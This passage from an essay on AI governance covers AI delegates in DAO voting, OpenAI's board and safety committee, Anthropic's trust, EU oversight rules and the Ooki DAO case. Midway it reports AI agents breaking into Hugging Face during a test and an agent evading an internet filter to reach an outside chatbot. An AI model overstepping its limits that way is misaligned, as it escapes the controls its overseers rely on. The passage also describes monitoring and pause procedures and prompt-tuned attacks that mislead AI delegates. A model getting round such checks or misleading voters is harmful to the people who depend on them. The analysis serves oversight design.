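The human figure is about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, which shrinks the agent's advantage from 16 percentage points to about four. Most of the votes were also easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the tokens on average. A program that approved every change might have scored nearly as well, but the study doesn't report that baseline.

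The agent matched the outcome on only 54% of the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had at most 60% of the tokens. On the 118 of these with a simple choice for or against, it matched 58%. Coin flips would do at least that well on those 118 about one time in 20.

The agent could see the running vote count, which might have explained its high overall score, so Capponi and colleagues ran it again without the count or the current discussion. It changed its choice on 134 proposals but matched 91.7% of the outcomes. The model's training data might still have included information about some of the older votes.

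The study also claims that the agent's choices made economic sense. In three of the four groups in the table, the token's price rose after 46% to 52% of the votes, about as often as for the options that people adopted. In the smallest group, it rose after only 32%, compared with 47% for the adopted options. This comparison shows little, because the agent and the voters mostly chose the same option. When they disagreed, the agent's option was never carried out, so its effect on the price is unknown.

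### Agreement with whom?

Matching past outcomes doesn't show that an agent represents small holders, because large holders largely determine those outcomes. Suppose three funds hold 400,000 tokens between them and 1,000 people hold 100 each. The funds vote for a proposal and the people all vote against it, so it passes with 80% of the tokens. An agent that also votes for it matches the outcome but votes the opposite way from 1,000 of the 1,003 voters.

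On the contested proposals, however, the agent's vote matched an average of 67% of the voters but only 45% of the tokens, so it was closer to the typical voter than to the large holders. This is the study's best evidence that AI delegates could offset concentrated ownership. But the comparison leaves out people who don't vote, and they are the main group AI delegates are meant to serve.

A better test would give agents to a few hundred small holders and have both the agents and the holders vote on contested proposals. The holders would be paid to study the proposals and would vote without seeing their agents' choices. Comparing the votes would show how often each agent voted as its owner would have after careful thought. DAO-AI couldn't measure this because its agent didn't represent a particular holder.

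### When thousands of delegates share a model

Buterin worries about what he calls AI monoculture. He thinks there are at most about twenty distinct models, "really more like three", and notes that developers often train open models on the outputs of the leading ones. A thousand AI delegates could therefore all make the same mistake while appearing to vote independently.

Training each agent on its owner's writing would help only partly, because the agents would have different goals but still use the same model to work out what a proposal does. If a proposal to lower fees also hands over an upgrade key, and the model overlooks the key transfer, agents for a cautious owner and a greedy one might both approve it. If a shared model misreads 2% of proposals badly enough to swing the vote, a DAO that votes on 100 proposals has an 87% chance of making at least one such mistake.

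In a small test by the MIT Media Lab, two models from different companies, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered one question eight times. All 16 answers chose the same one of five options, a tightly limited pilot. This agreement could reflect good judgment rather than a shared bias, since a small pilot is often sensible. A useful experiment would ask many questions with known answers and count how often different models got the same ones wrong.

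Attackers can also word proposals to mislead the agents. The person who persuaded Freysa to release its money had to pay for each message, but someone attacking AI delegates could privately try thousands of versions on a copy of a popular model and submit only the one that works. Comments outside the proposal might also influence an agent. DAO-AI's agent counted positive and negative forum comments, so a flood of fake enthusiasm might affect its vote. Capponi and colleagues leave deliberately misleading prompts for future testing, so their results don't show how well the agent would resist them. Xia and colleagues found only isolated studies of AI systems as participants in governance, and no unified account of the security problems.

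AI delegates make buying a vote more expensive. In the earlier example of a DAO with 10 million tokens, if AI delegates raised the opposing vote to 4 million tokens, the attacker's cost would rise from about $25 million to about $200 million. Delegates that run around the clock could also have responded to the last-minute votes for Compound's Proposal 289. But an attacker who finds wording that misleads a popular model doesn't have to buy any tokens.

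The company that supplies the model gains influence too. If AI delegates cast 60% of a DAO's votes and half of those votes come from one company's model, that company can affect 30% of the vote with a single update. It could do this by accident, since a change meant to make the model more cautious could also make it oppose riskier proposals. Owners can avoid sudden updates by running an open model on their own computers, although they would still share its faults with everyone else who uses it. Anyone can look up how many votes a human delegate controls, but when voting is anonymous, people might not be able to tell that most voters use the same model.

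### Owners who stop checking

Buterin's agent asks its owner only when a matter is important and the agent is unsure, although Traders Union describes the rule as if either condition were enough. If a DAO votes on 1,000 proposals a year, 50 of them important, and the agent is unsure about a random 10% of all proposals, the owner gets about five questions a year under Buterin's rule and about 145 under the Traders Union version.

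The owner can easily answer five questions, but the agent then casts the other 45 important votes alone. Those include the cases where the agent is confident and wrong, which the owner would most want to catch. A proposal designed to mislead the agent would probably also sound routine by design. The looser rule would also send those 45 votes to the owner, but so many questions could cause approval fatigue.

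As with coding agents, even a careful owner would probably rely on the agent's summary and repeat any mistake in it. Links to the original text and the strongest public objection would help. A second opinion from a different model would also help, and Buterin suggests this for risky actions by agents.

### When AI delegates vote on AI

Mistakes by AI delegates are especially serious when the vote concerns an AI system. Suppose a DAO's trading agent starts taking dangerous risks because its model assesses a new kind of loan incorrectly. The members propose to shut it down, but most of them vote through AI delegates built on the same model. The delegates make the same error and vote to keep the agent running. The vote fails as an independent check because the same model produced both the agent's decisions and most members' votes.

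The same problem arises when a DAO votes on a limit for AI delegates or a switch to another supplier. Even without any desire for power, a delegate told to maximize growth, as in DAO-AI, would favor keeping a profitable agent even if its owners would prefer a safer one. In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn more broadly that AI could weaken human oversight of DAOs, because its decisions are opaque and nobody clearly answers for them.

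AI delegates could raise turnout while fewer people take part. Suppose 1,000 people vote with 5% of a DAO's tokens. After the DAO introduces AI delegates, turnout rises to 40%, but 700 of those people stop reading proposals because their agents vote on their behalf. Software alone can now meet a 4% quorum on every vote, so meeting it no longer shows that enough people cared about the question. DAOs should report how many votes people cast themselves, although they can't easily verify this when an agent can use its owner's key.

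AI delegates could make stopping an AI system much faster, because software can vote within minutes. A DAO could let AI delegates vote to pause a system but require people to vote on restarting it. The main risk is a false alarm, as with a pause that needs only one signature.

### Caps, human votes and reversals

Limiting how many votes one delegate can hold would be useless if each agent votes only for its owner, so the limit would have to apply to each model or supplier. Sealed hardware could prove which model produced a vote, though this would reduce privacy somewhat, and someone could still register a slightly altered copy as a different model. A cap on all AI votes together avoids that problem but gives owners a reason to pass off their agents' votes as their own. An identity check would confirm that a person owns the account, but not that the person had read the proposal.

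Requiring people to vote themselves makes the most sense for a short list of questions, such as who can pause an AI system or whether AI delegates may vote at all. Low turnout would then return for those questions, making them cheap to attack again. The rule is safer if a failed quorum leaves the existing limits in place. The list also needs protection, because AI delegates that could vote on it could remove the requirement that people vote themselves.

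A period in which owners can reverse their agents' votes would help in close decisions, but it might not change lopsided ones if few owners check. Suppose a proposal passes by 3 million tokens to 1 million, with AI delegates casting all the votes in favor. Owners would have to switch 1 million tokens to defeat it. If the owners of only 5% of the winning tokens check their agents' votes, they can switch at most 150,000. The DAO also has to wait until the period ends before carrying out the decision, because changing votes afterwards can't reverse a payment. As with a timelock, orders to pause a system should be exempt from this wait.

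Regular spot checks would take less attention than having everyone review everything. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, Buterin has called handing governance to an AI a "bad idea" and proposed that developers compete to supply models, with a human jury checking any result that someone challenges. Language models would help the jurors, which could bring back the shared errors unless the jurors also read the evidence themselves.

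A DAO could apply the same idea to personal agents by choosing 100 owners at random for each important vote and paying them to decide without seeing their agents' choices. If the agents had misrepresented 30% of all owners, the sample estimate would usually fall between about 21% and 39%, which is high enough to justify delaying the decision. This would work only if most of the chosen owners took part, because those who answer may follow the DAO more closely than the rest.

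## Company committees: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

A DAO might ask a panel of people who study the evidence to check its AI delegates, and small groups of this kind already make the main decisions at the largest AI companies. Directors and trustees can question staff and read confidential test results, but they usually hold no keys, so they depend on others to carry out their orders. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

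### What OpenAI's board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. The nonprofit's board fully controlled the subsidiary and could hire and fire the chief executive. The board's duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity came before any duty to make money for investors. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology would not cover systems beyond that point.

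Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote. Neither did the other investors.

The board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. Three other directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so four votes were enough to remove the head of the company.

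### The five days

On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and told him on a video call. In its public statement, the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening.

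The next day, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Talks failed on Sunday, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

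Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The other three directors who had voted against Altman gave up their seats by agreement. No court, regulator or shareholder had overruled them.

### Why the board backed down

Some people conclude that the board had authority only on paper. The employees could leave, and Microsoft had the computers and the legal rights to keep working with OpenAI's existing technology. If the directors had held out, they might have had full control of a company with hardly any staff. Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist that self-governance by companies cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

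But the board did have some bargaining power. Altman stayed off the board for more than three months and had to accept an outside investigation.

A better-prepared board might also have achieved more with the same powers. OpenAI's board gave employees no reason to believe that Altman had misled it, and Murati, whom it had chosen as interim chief, soon supported his return. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, found that the old board had not expected to destabilize the company. The directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Toner has said they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. The secrecy made the vote possible, but it also meant that nobody else was ready to defend the decision.

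Others think the dismissal was a mistake. WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board then gave him back his board seat in March 2024.

The former directors have described more serious problems. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed this evidence. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its discretion. Directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust,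 even if his conduct doesn't require it.

Poor preparation helps explain why the board lost so quickly, but not why employees and a business partner could undo a lawful decision. They could still have rebuilt the company elsewhere if the board had made a clearer public statement.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the board, and Altman was one of its leaders (Carrier Management, 2024). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he left the committee that September. OpenAI said at the same time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee consisted of OpenAI directors. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (The Verge Today) compares it to Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule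 Meta on some content decisions, but notes that no Meta directors sit on the Oversight Board.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had reviewed the plan for about a year. OpenAI's undertakings to them included the following:

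- The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release that the company's own rules would allow.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive its safety information.
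- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes to this structure.

These terms give the committee more formal power than it had in 2024, and two state officials could go to court if OpenAI broke its promises. But the Foundation can't oversee the company very independently if the same people run both. Taylor chairs both boards, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

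The committee has since gained a safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He also joined the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. As a government adviser, he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Even expert members depend on what employees tell them. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* argues that the formal structure became both more important and more opaque as safety leaders left or changed jobs. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that evaluated catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders in each risk area reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity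 Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Either arrangement could produce good evaluations, but the committee would find it harder to get an independent view if the people who build a model also supply all the evidence about it.

### Who paused training in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most advanced models several times in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a security test. Early evidence also suggested that a new model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

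OpenAI also set up a faster procedure for individual alarms:

1. Software checks the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text.
2. If the software finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a call to the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

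The fourth step makes stopping the default unless someone proves that the alarm is false, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. A committee that had to meet first could hardly respond in 30 minutes. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, a modest increase for a stop that doesn't depend on several directors being available.

But step 2 means people partly rely on AI to decide whether to stop AI. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Staff then need a way to check the automated investigators, or a shared flaw could hide the problem from everyone with the authority to pause.

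In September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

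It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered these pauses, approved them or only heard about them afterwards. Altman presented the August pause as the company's own action, and the alarm procedure that OpenAI describes relies on staff. Because Altman supported that pause, it shows only that OpenAI can stop training when its chief executive agrees, and he might not agree next time. The committee's power to overrule management would be easier to judge if OpenAI disclosed a case in which the committee blocked a model release that executives wanted.

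### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave part of its shareholders' power to an outside body. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this body as five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock, called Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, but they don't run the company or approve individual models.

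Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could put safety ahead of profit. But normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of such a company. The trust was meant to make a majority of directors answerable to people with a different goal from the shareholders'. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents this as the main innovation in the company's design. The trust and Anthropic have the same legal purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

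Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the existing trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, in consultation with Anthropic. This keeps shareholders from filling the trust with their allies, but it also gives the public no say. Because terms are short, a trustee who disagrees with the others can soon lose the seat.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was also one of the original five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs,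 who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier, was no longer on the list.

The four current trustees have experience of large institutions, but none is an AI safety researcher by profession. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Their experience may be enough for choosing directors, but the lack of a safety researcher is a weakness if the trustees have to judge for themselves whether the company's executives are playing down a technical risk.

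The trust's stock entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice gives trustees a chance to object or replace directors, but it doesn't let them veto the action or give them regular access to safety tests. Under a 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, executives had to share their assessment of a potentially dangerous new model with the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. Trustees' access to information is less secure under a company policy than under the charter, because the company can change its policy more easily.

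### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust can elect four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering also gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a new source of control. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand that the company's leaders would have extra voting power for the first time.

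Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which decides the three other board seats |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
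| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The co-founders vote their single share as a group. According to Lichtenberg, if most of them can't agree, the share's vote follows the way the Class A votes split. With all seven in the group, any four can control the general vote, however little of Anthropic they own. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but doing so would not reduce this power.

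If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the founders' share and the employees' Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' control would therefore end about a year and a half after their number fell below three. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outside investors to replace directors quickly. Unlike the founders' share, the trust's stock has no expiry date.

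### Who can overrule the trust

Shareholders can change or abolish the trust's powers without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in 2023, because the trust was an experiment and might be badly designed. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), shareholders needed either 75% of the voting power, excluding some kinds of stock, or majorities of the founders' and investors' stock.

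Critics originally worried that a few large investors could use this provision. In 2026, Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion, but Class N shares give such partners almost no votes. The founders and employees are now more likely to use it. According to thezvi, together they can overrule the trust, and the employees' power depends mostly on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity.

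If this reading is correct, the trust can resist the founders only as long as enough employees take its side. At OpenAI, more than 90% of employees sided with their chief executive against the board. They had to threaten to quit, whereas Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote. An override that needs employees' agreement is still safer than one the founders could use alone, and pledging stock to charity weakens the financial reason to support the founders. But the trust would be most useful in a crisis where the trustees and the company's leaders disagreed, and employees might well have more confidence in the leaders than in trustees they have never met.

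People outside Anthropic cannot easily force the trustees to act. When Anthropic created the trust, the rules gave the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, the power to enforce them. The rules did not give this power to people harmed by Anthropic's models.

### Could the trust stop a model?

Trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. Nor can they directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If they wanted to withdraw a dangerous model that he supported, they would have to work through the board:

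1. The trustees learn of the danger.
2. They persuade the directors they elected, or replace them.
3. Those four directors outvote the other three and order the company to withdraw the model.
4. If Amodei refuses, the board replaces him.
5. Employees take the model offline, and cloud companies that sell access to it do the same.

The first and last steps are the weakest. Trustees may not hear about a danger unless management reports it, and the order has no effect until people with access to the computers follow it. With one seat empty, the trustees could also split two against two, and if they decide by simple majority, a tie would leave the existing directors in place.

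The board has its own safety and risk committee, which could speed up the first three steps. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members in October as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. KSL also reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, serves on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules would normally require that committee to be independent, but they exempt companies controlled by one shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's control over the board was supposed to check management, but it also lets management help choose candidates.

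A long halt would be financially difficult for Anthropic, though a short one probably would not. At the end of September, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Even with no revenue, it could make payments at that rate for almost 23 months, not counting salaries and other costs. The share offering added to this reserve. Directors could therefore afford to withdraw a model for some months, but employees' and investors' shares would still lose value.

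### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement on AI safety. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust both depend on management for information, a problem that an outside auditor could address. The auditor would need access to the models, incident records and staff, and would have to report to the committee or trust without needing management's approval. US law already requires the audit committees of listed companies to hire and supervise the accountants who audit their accounts, and a company that can't produce audited accounts may lose its listing.

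The accord has no comparable penalty. It is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor might embarrass itself and lose customers, but the accord would not force it to withdraw a model. The accord also adds less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees, than at a company without one. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are stronger, because those officials have legal powers over the Foundation.

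### Committees and keys

Committees are usually strongest on authority and information, and weakest on reach, among the five tests of human override. OpenAI's committee can ask why a test result changed, hear from people who disagree and consider a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, all without publishing details that would help an attacker. A multisig counts signatures and cannot check whether the signers understood what they signed, but once enough people have signed, it acts even if the staff object.

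The three members of Bittensor's Triumvirate both discuss upgrades and hold the keys that carry them out. An AI company could similarly set up its computers so that a new model can't go into service until several committee members approve it electronically. Managers then couldn't release it first and consult the committee later. The members would have to check that the model they were approving was the one they had reviewed, or they could repeat the mistake of Bybit's executives. They would also need deputies, because one unreachable member could delay an urgent security fix.

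Holding a key to OpenAI's systems would not have saved its board in 2023. The directors wanted the company to keep working under a different leader, which required hundreds of skilled people to stay. With control of every server, the directors could have shut down ChatGPT, but they still couldn't have made anyone build its successor or stopped Microsoft from hiring the staff.

Stopping a model takes far less cooperation than running a company. A few engineers can shut down a service even if most of their colleagues disagree, as long as the others don't restore it and no copy is running elsewhere. The 2023 crisis is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears about whether staff would obey an order to halt a model. Employees threatened to leave because they were losing a leader and possibly a large sum of money. A two-week delay to protect the public would give them less reason to leave,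 though an indefinite shutdown of the company's main product might provoke the same reaction.

As with a multisig, a company can make stopping a model easier than restarting it by letting staff on duty pause it and requiring the committee's approval to resume. This works only if the committee hears about every pause, however short. Otherwise, managers could decide for themselves that an alarm was too minor to report.

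## Who is answerable: the EU two-person rule and the Ooki DAO judgment

Anonymous token holders and key-holders are harder to hold to account than a company's directors, who are named people whom a court can question or order to act. The European Union's AI Act sets out what the overseers of a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The closest rulings on who is liable for a group's decisions come from crypto, since mainstream AI has not yet seriously adopted decentralized governance, according to Allen and colleagues.

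### What Article 14 requires

High-risk systems under the Act include AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or identifies faces. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the online text of the rule on human oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

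- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Freezing an AI agent's wallet in the middle of a series of trades might not meet the last requirement, because the program would keep running and the half-finished trades could lose money.

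Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who needs a manager's permission for every override has little authority. Article 14 warns about over-reliance but doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a notice on the screen might satisfy the wording without making people more careful.

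None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That list includes hiring, credit and biometric identification. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which Annex I covers, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

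### Two people for each identification

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with those of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match there can lead to an arrest. The exception could therefore remove the second check where people need it most.

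The two-person rule requires two reviewers to approve an action, so if either refuses, nothing happens to the person on camera. This is safer than a multisig that needs five of seven signatures to stop a system, where disagreement can keep the system running.

The second reviewer catches more errors if the two reviewers judge "separately". If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm about 10 of every 1,000 false matches. If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, that number rises to about 55.

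The law doesn't require the reviewers to be very independent. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says they may come from the same organization and may include the person operating the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Two colleagues looking at the same screen could therefore satisfy the rule, even though Bybit's three executives all approved a false transaction that way.

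### Could a vote or a multisig comply?

Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so an AI delegate can't be one of the overseers. The text doesn't mention votes or multisigs, or say whether one person must be able to stop the system alone. It therefore leaves open how the rule applies to shared control, and the courts have not had to settle that question.

A token vote would probably not comply. Under the law, overseers should be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a lender whose AI rejects 500 applicants a day can't hold a vote on each one. The lender also couldn't ensure that the voters were trained, because anyone can buy tokens. But token holders could elect and dismiss a trained team, much as shareholders elect a board.

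A multisig of strangers would be faster but would have a similar problem. If the signers use pseudonyms, nobody can show that two keys belong to two different people, let alone competent ones. Two signatures also don't prove that two people checked the match separately.

A multisig of named, trained staff could meet the two-person rule if each signer examined the images and recorded a decision before seeing the other's. Any one of them should be able to stop the system. A five-of-seven threshold for stopping it is hard to reconcile with a "stop button", because the signers couldn't stop the system whenever three of them were out of reach.

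The Act places its duties on people, legal entities, public authorities and any "other body" that develops or uses the AI. It is still unclear whether a DAO with no legal form is such a body. A US court faced a similar question when a regulator sued Ooki DAO.

### How Ooki's founders gave away control

In June 2019, the company bZeroX launched software on Ethereum that let users put down collateral and bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. The owners, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, kept administrator keys that let them change the code, pause trading and withdrawals, and move users' funds. They used the keys several times to pause the software after apparent thefts, according to the *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* issued by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States.

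In August 2021, bZeroX transferred the keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. Using the keys then required a vote of token holders. Kistner told users that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders could do nothing because they had "given it all to the community".

The transfer weakened human override as well as accountability. Two founders had been able to pause trading on their own, but afterwards even an emergency pause needed a vote. Otherwise the business ran as before, charging fees without registering with the CFTC or checking its customers' identities.

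In September 2022, the founders settled with the CFTC without admitting or denying its findings. They agreed to pay $250,000 and to stop taking part in the DAO's governance, including voting. The CFTC sued the DAO itself the same day.

### Serving papers on a DAO

A lawsuit can't proceed until the plaintiff has formally delivered the papers to the defendant, and Ooki DAO had no known address or officers. The CFTC therefore submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted them on its discussion forum.

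Four crypto investors and advocacy groups objected, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm. One of their arguments was that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He found that Ooki DAO clearly knew about the case, since people had discussed it on the forum and the DAO had held an informal vote on how to respond. As a precaution, he had also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

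Orrick treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. In California, this is a group of people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and fairness must also require the law to recognize the group. He reasoned that the token holders were such a group and had consented by keeping tokens they could have sold. He considered their purpose, governing the software, lawful in itself even if they broke regulations in doing so. He also reasoned that fairness required recognizing the group because somebody had to be responsible for an unregistered trading platform.

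The objectors argued that people who vote at different times, or against each other, haven't agreed to anything. Orrick replied that they had agreed to govern together, whatever they thought of a particular proposal. He added that even holders who never voted seemed to be part of the DAO. The CFTC had made the narrower claim, in its settlement with the founders, that casting a vote makes a holder a member.

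### A judgment nobody contested

Ooki DAO never appeared in court. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, told Blockworks that anyone who defended the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

Nobody defended the DAO, so Judge Orrick assumed that the CFTC's factual claims were true, as courts do when a defendant doesn't respond. This makes the judgment weaker as a precedent. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also permanently banned the DAO from further violations and required the removal of its website. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also covered companies that provided web hosting or domain registration.

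Orrick thought shutting down the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect. But people with enough technical skill can use a smart contract without its website. Pausing the contracts would have required the token holders to vote. Most of them were anonymous, and the two the CFTC could identify had just promised the agency never to vote again.

### Lido's investors

The case against Lido DAO put large investors at risk of liability. Lido runs a service that earns rewards on customers' ether. A man named Samuels bought Lido tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss about a month later, and sued the DAO and four of its investors for selling unregistered securities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

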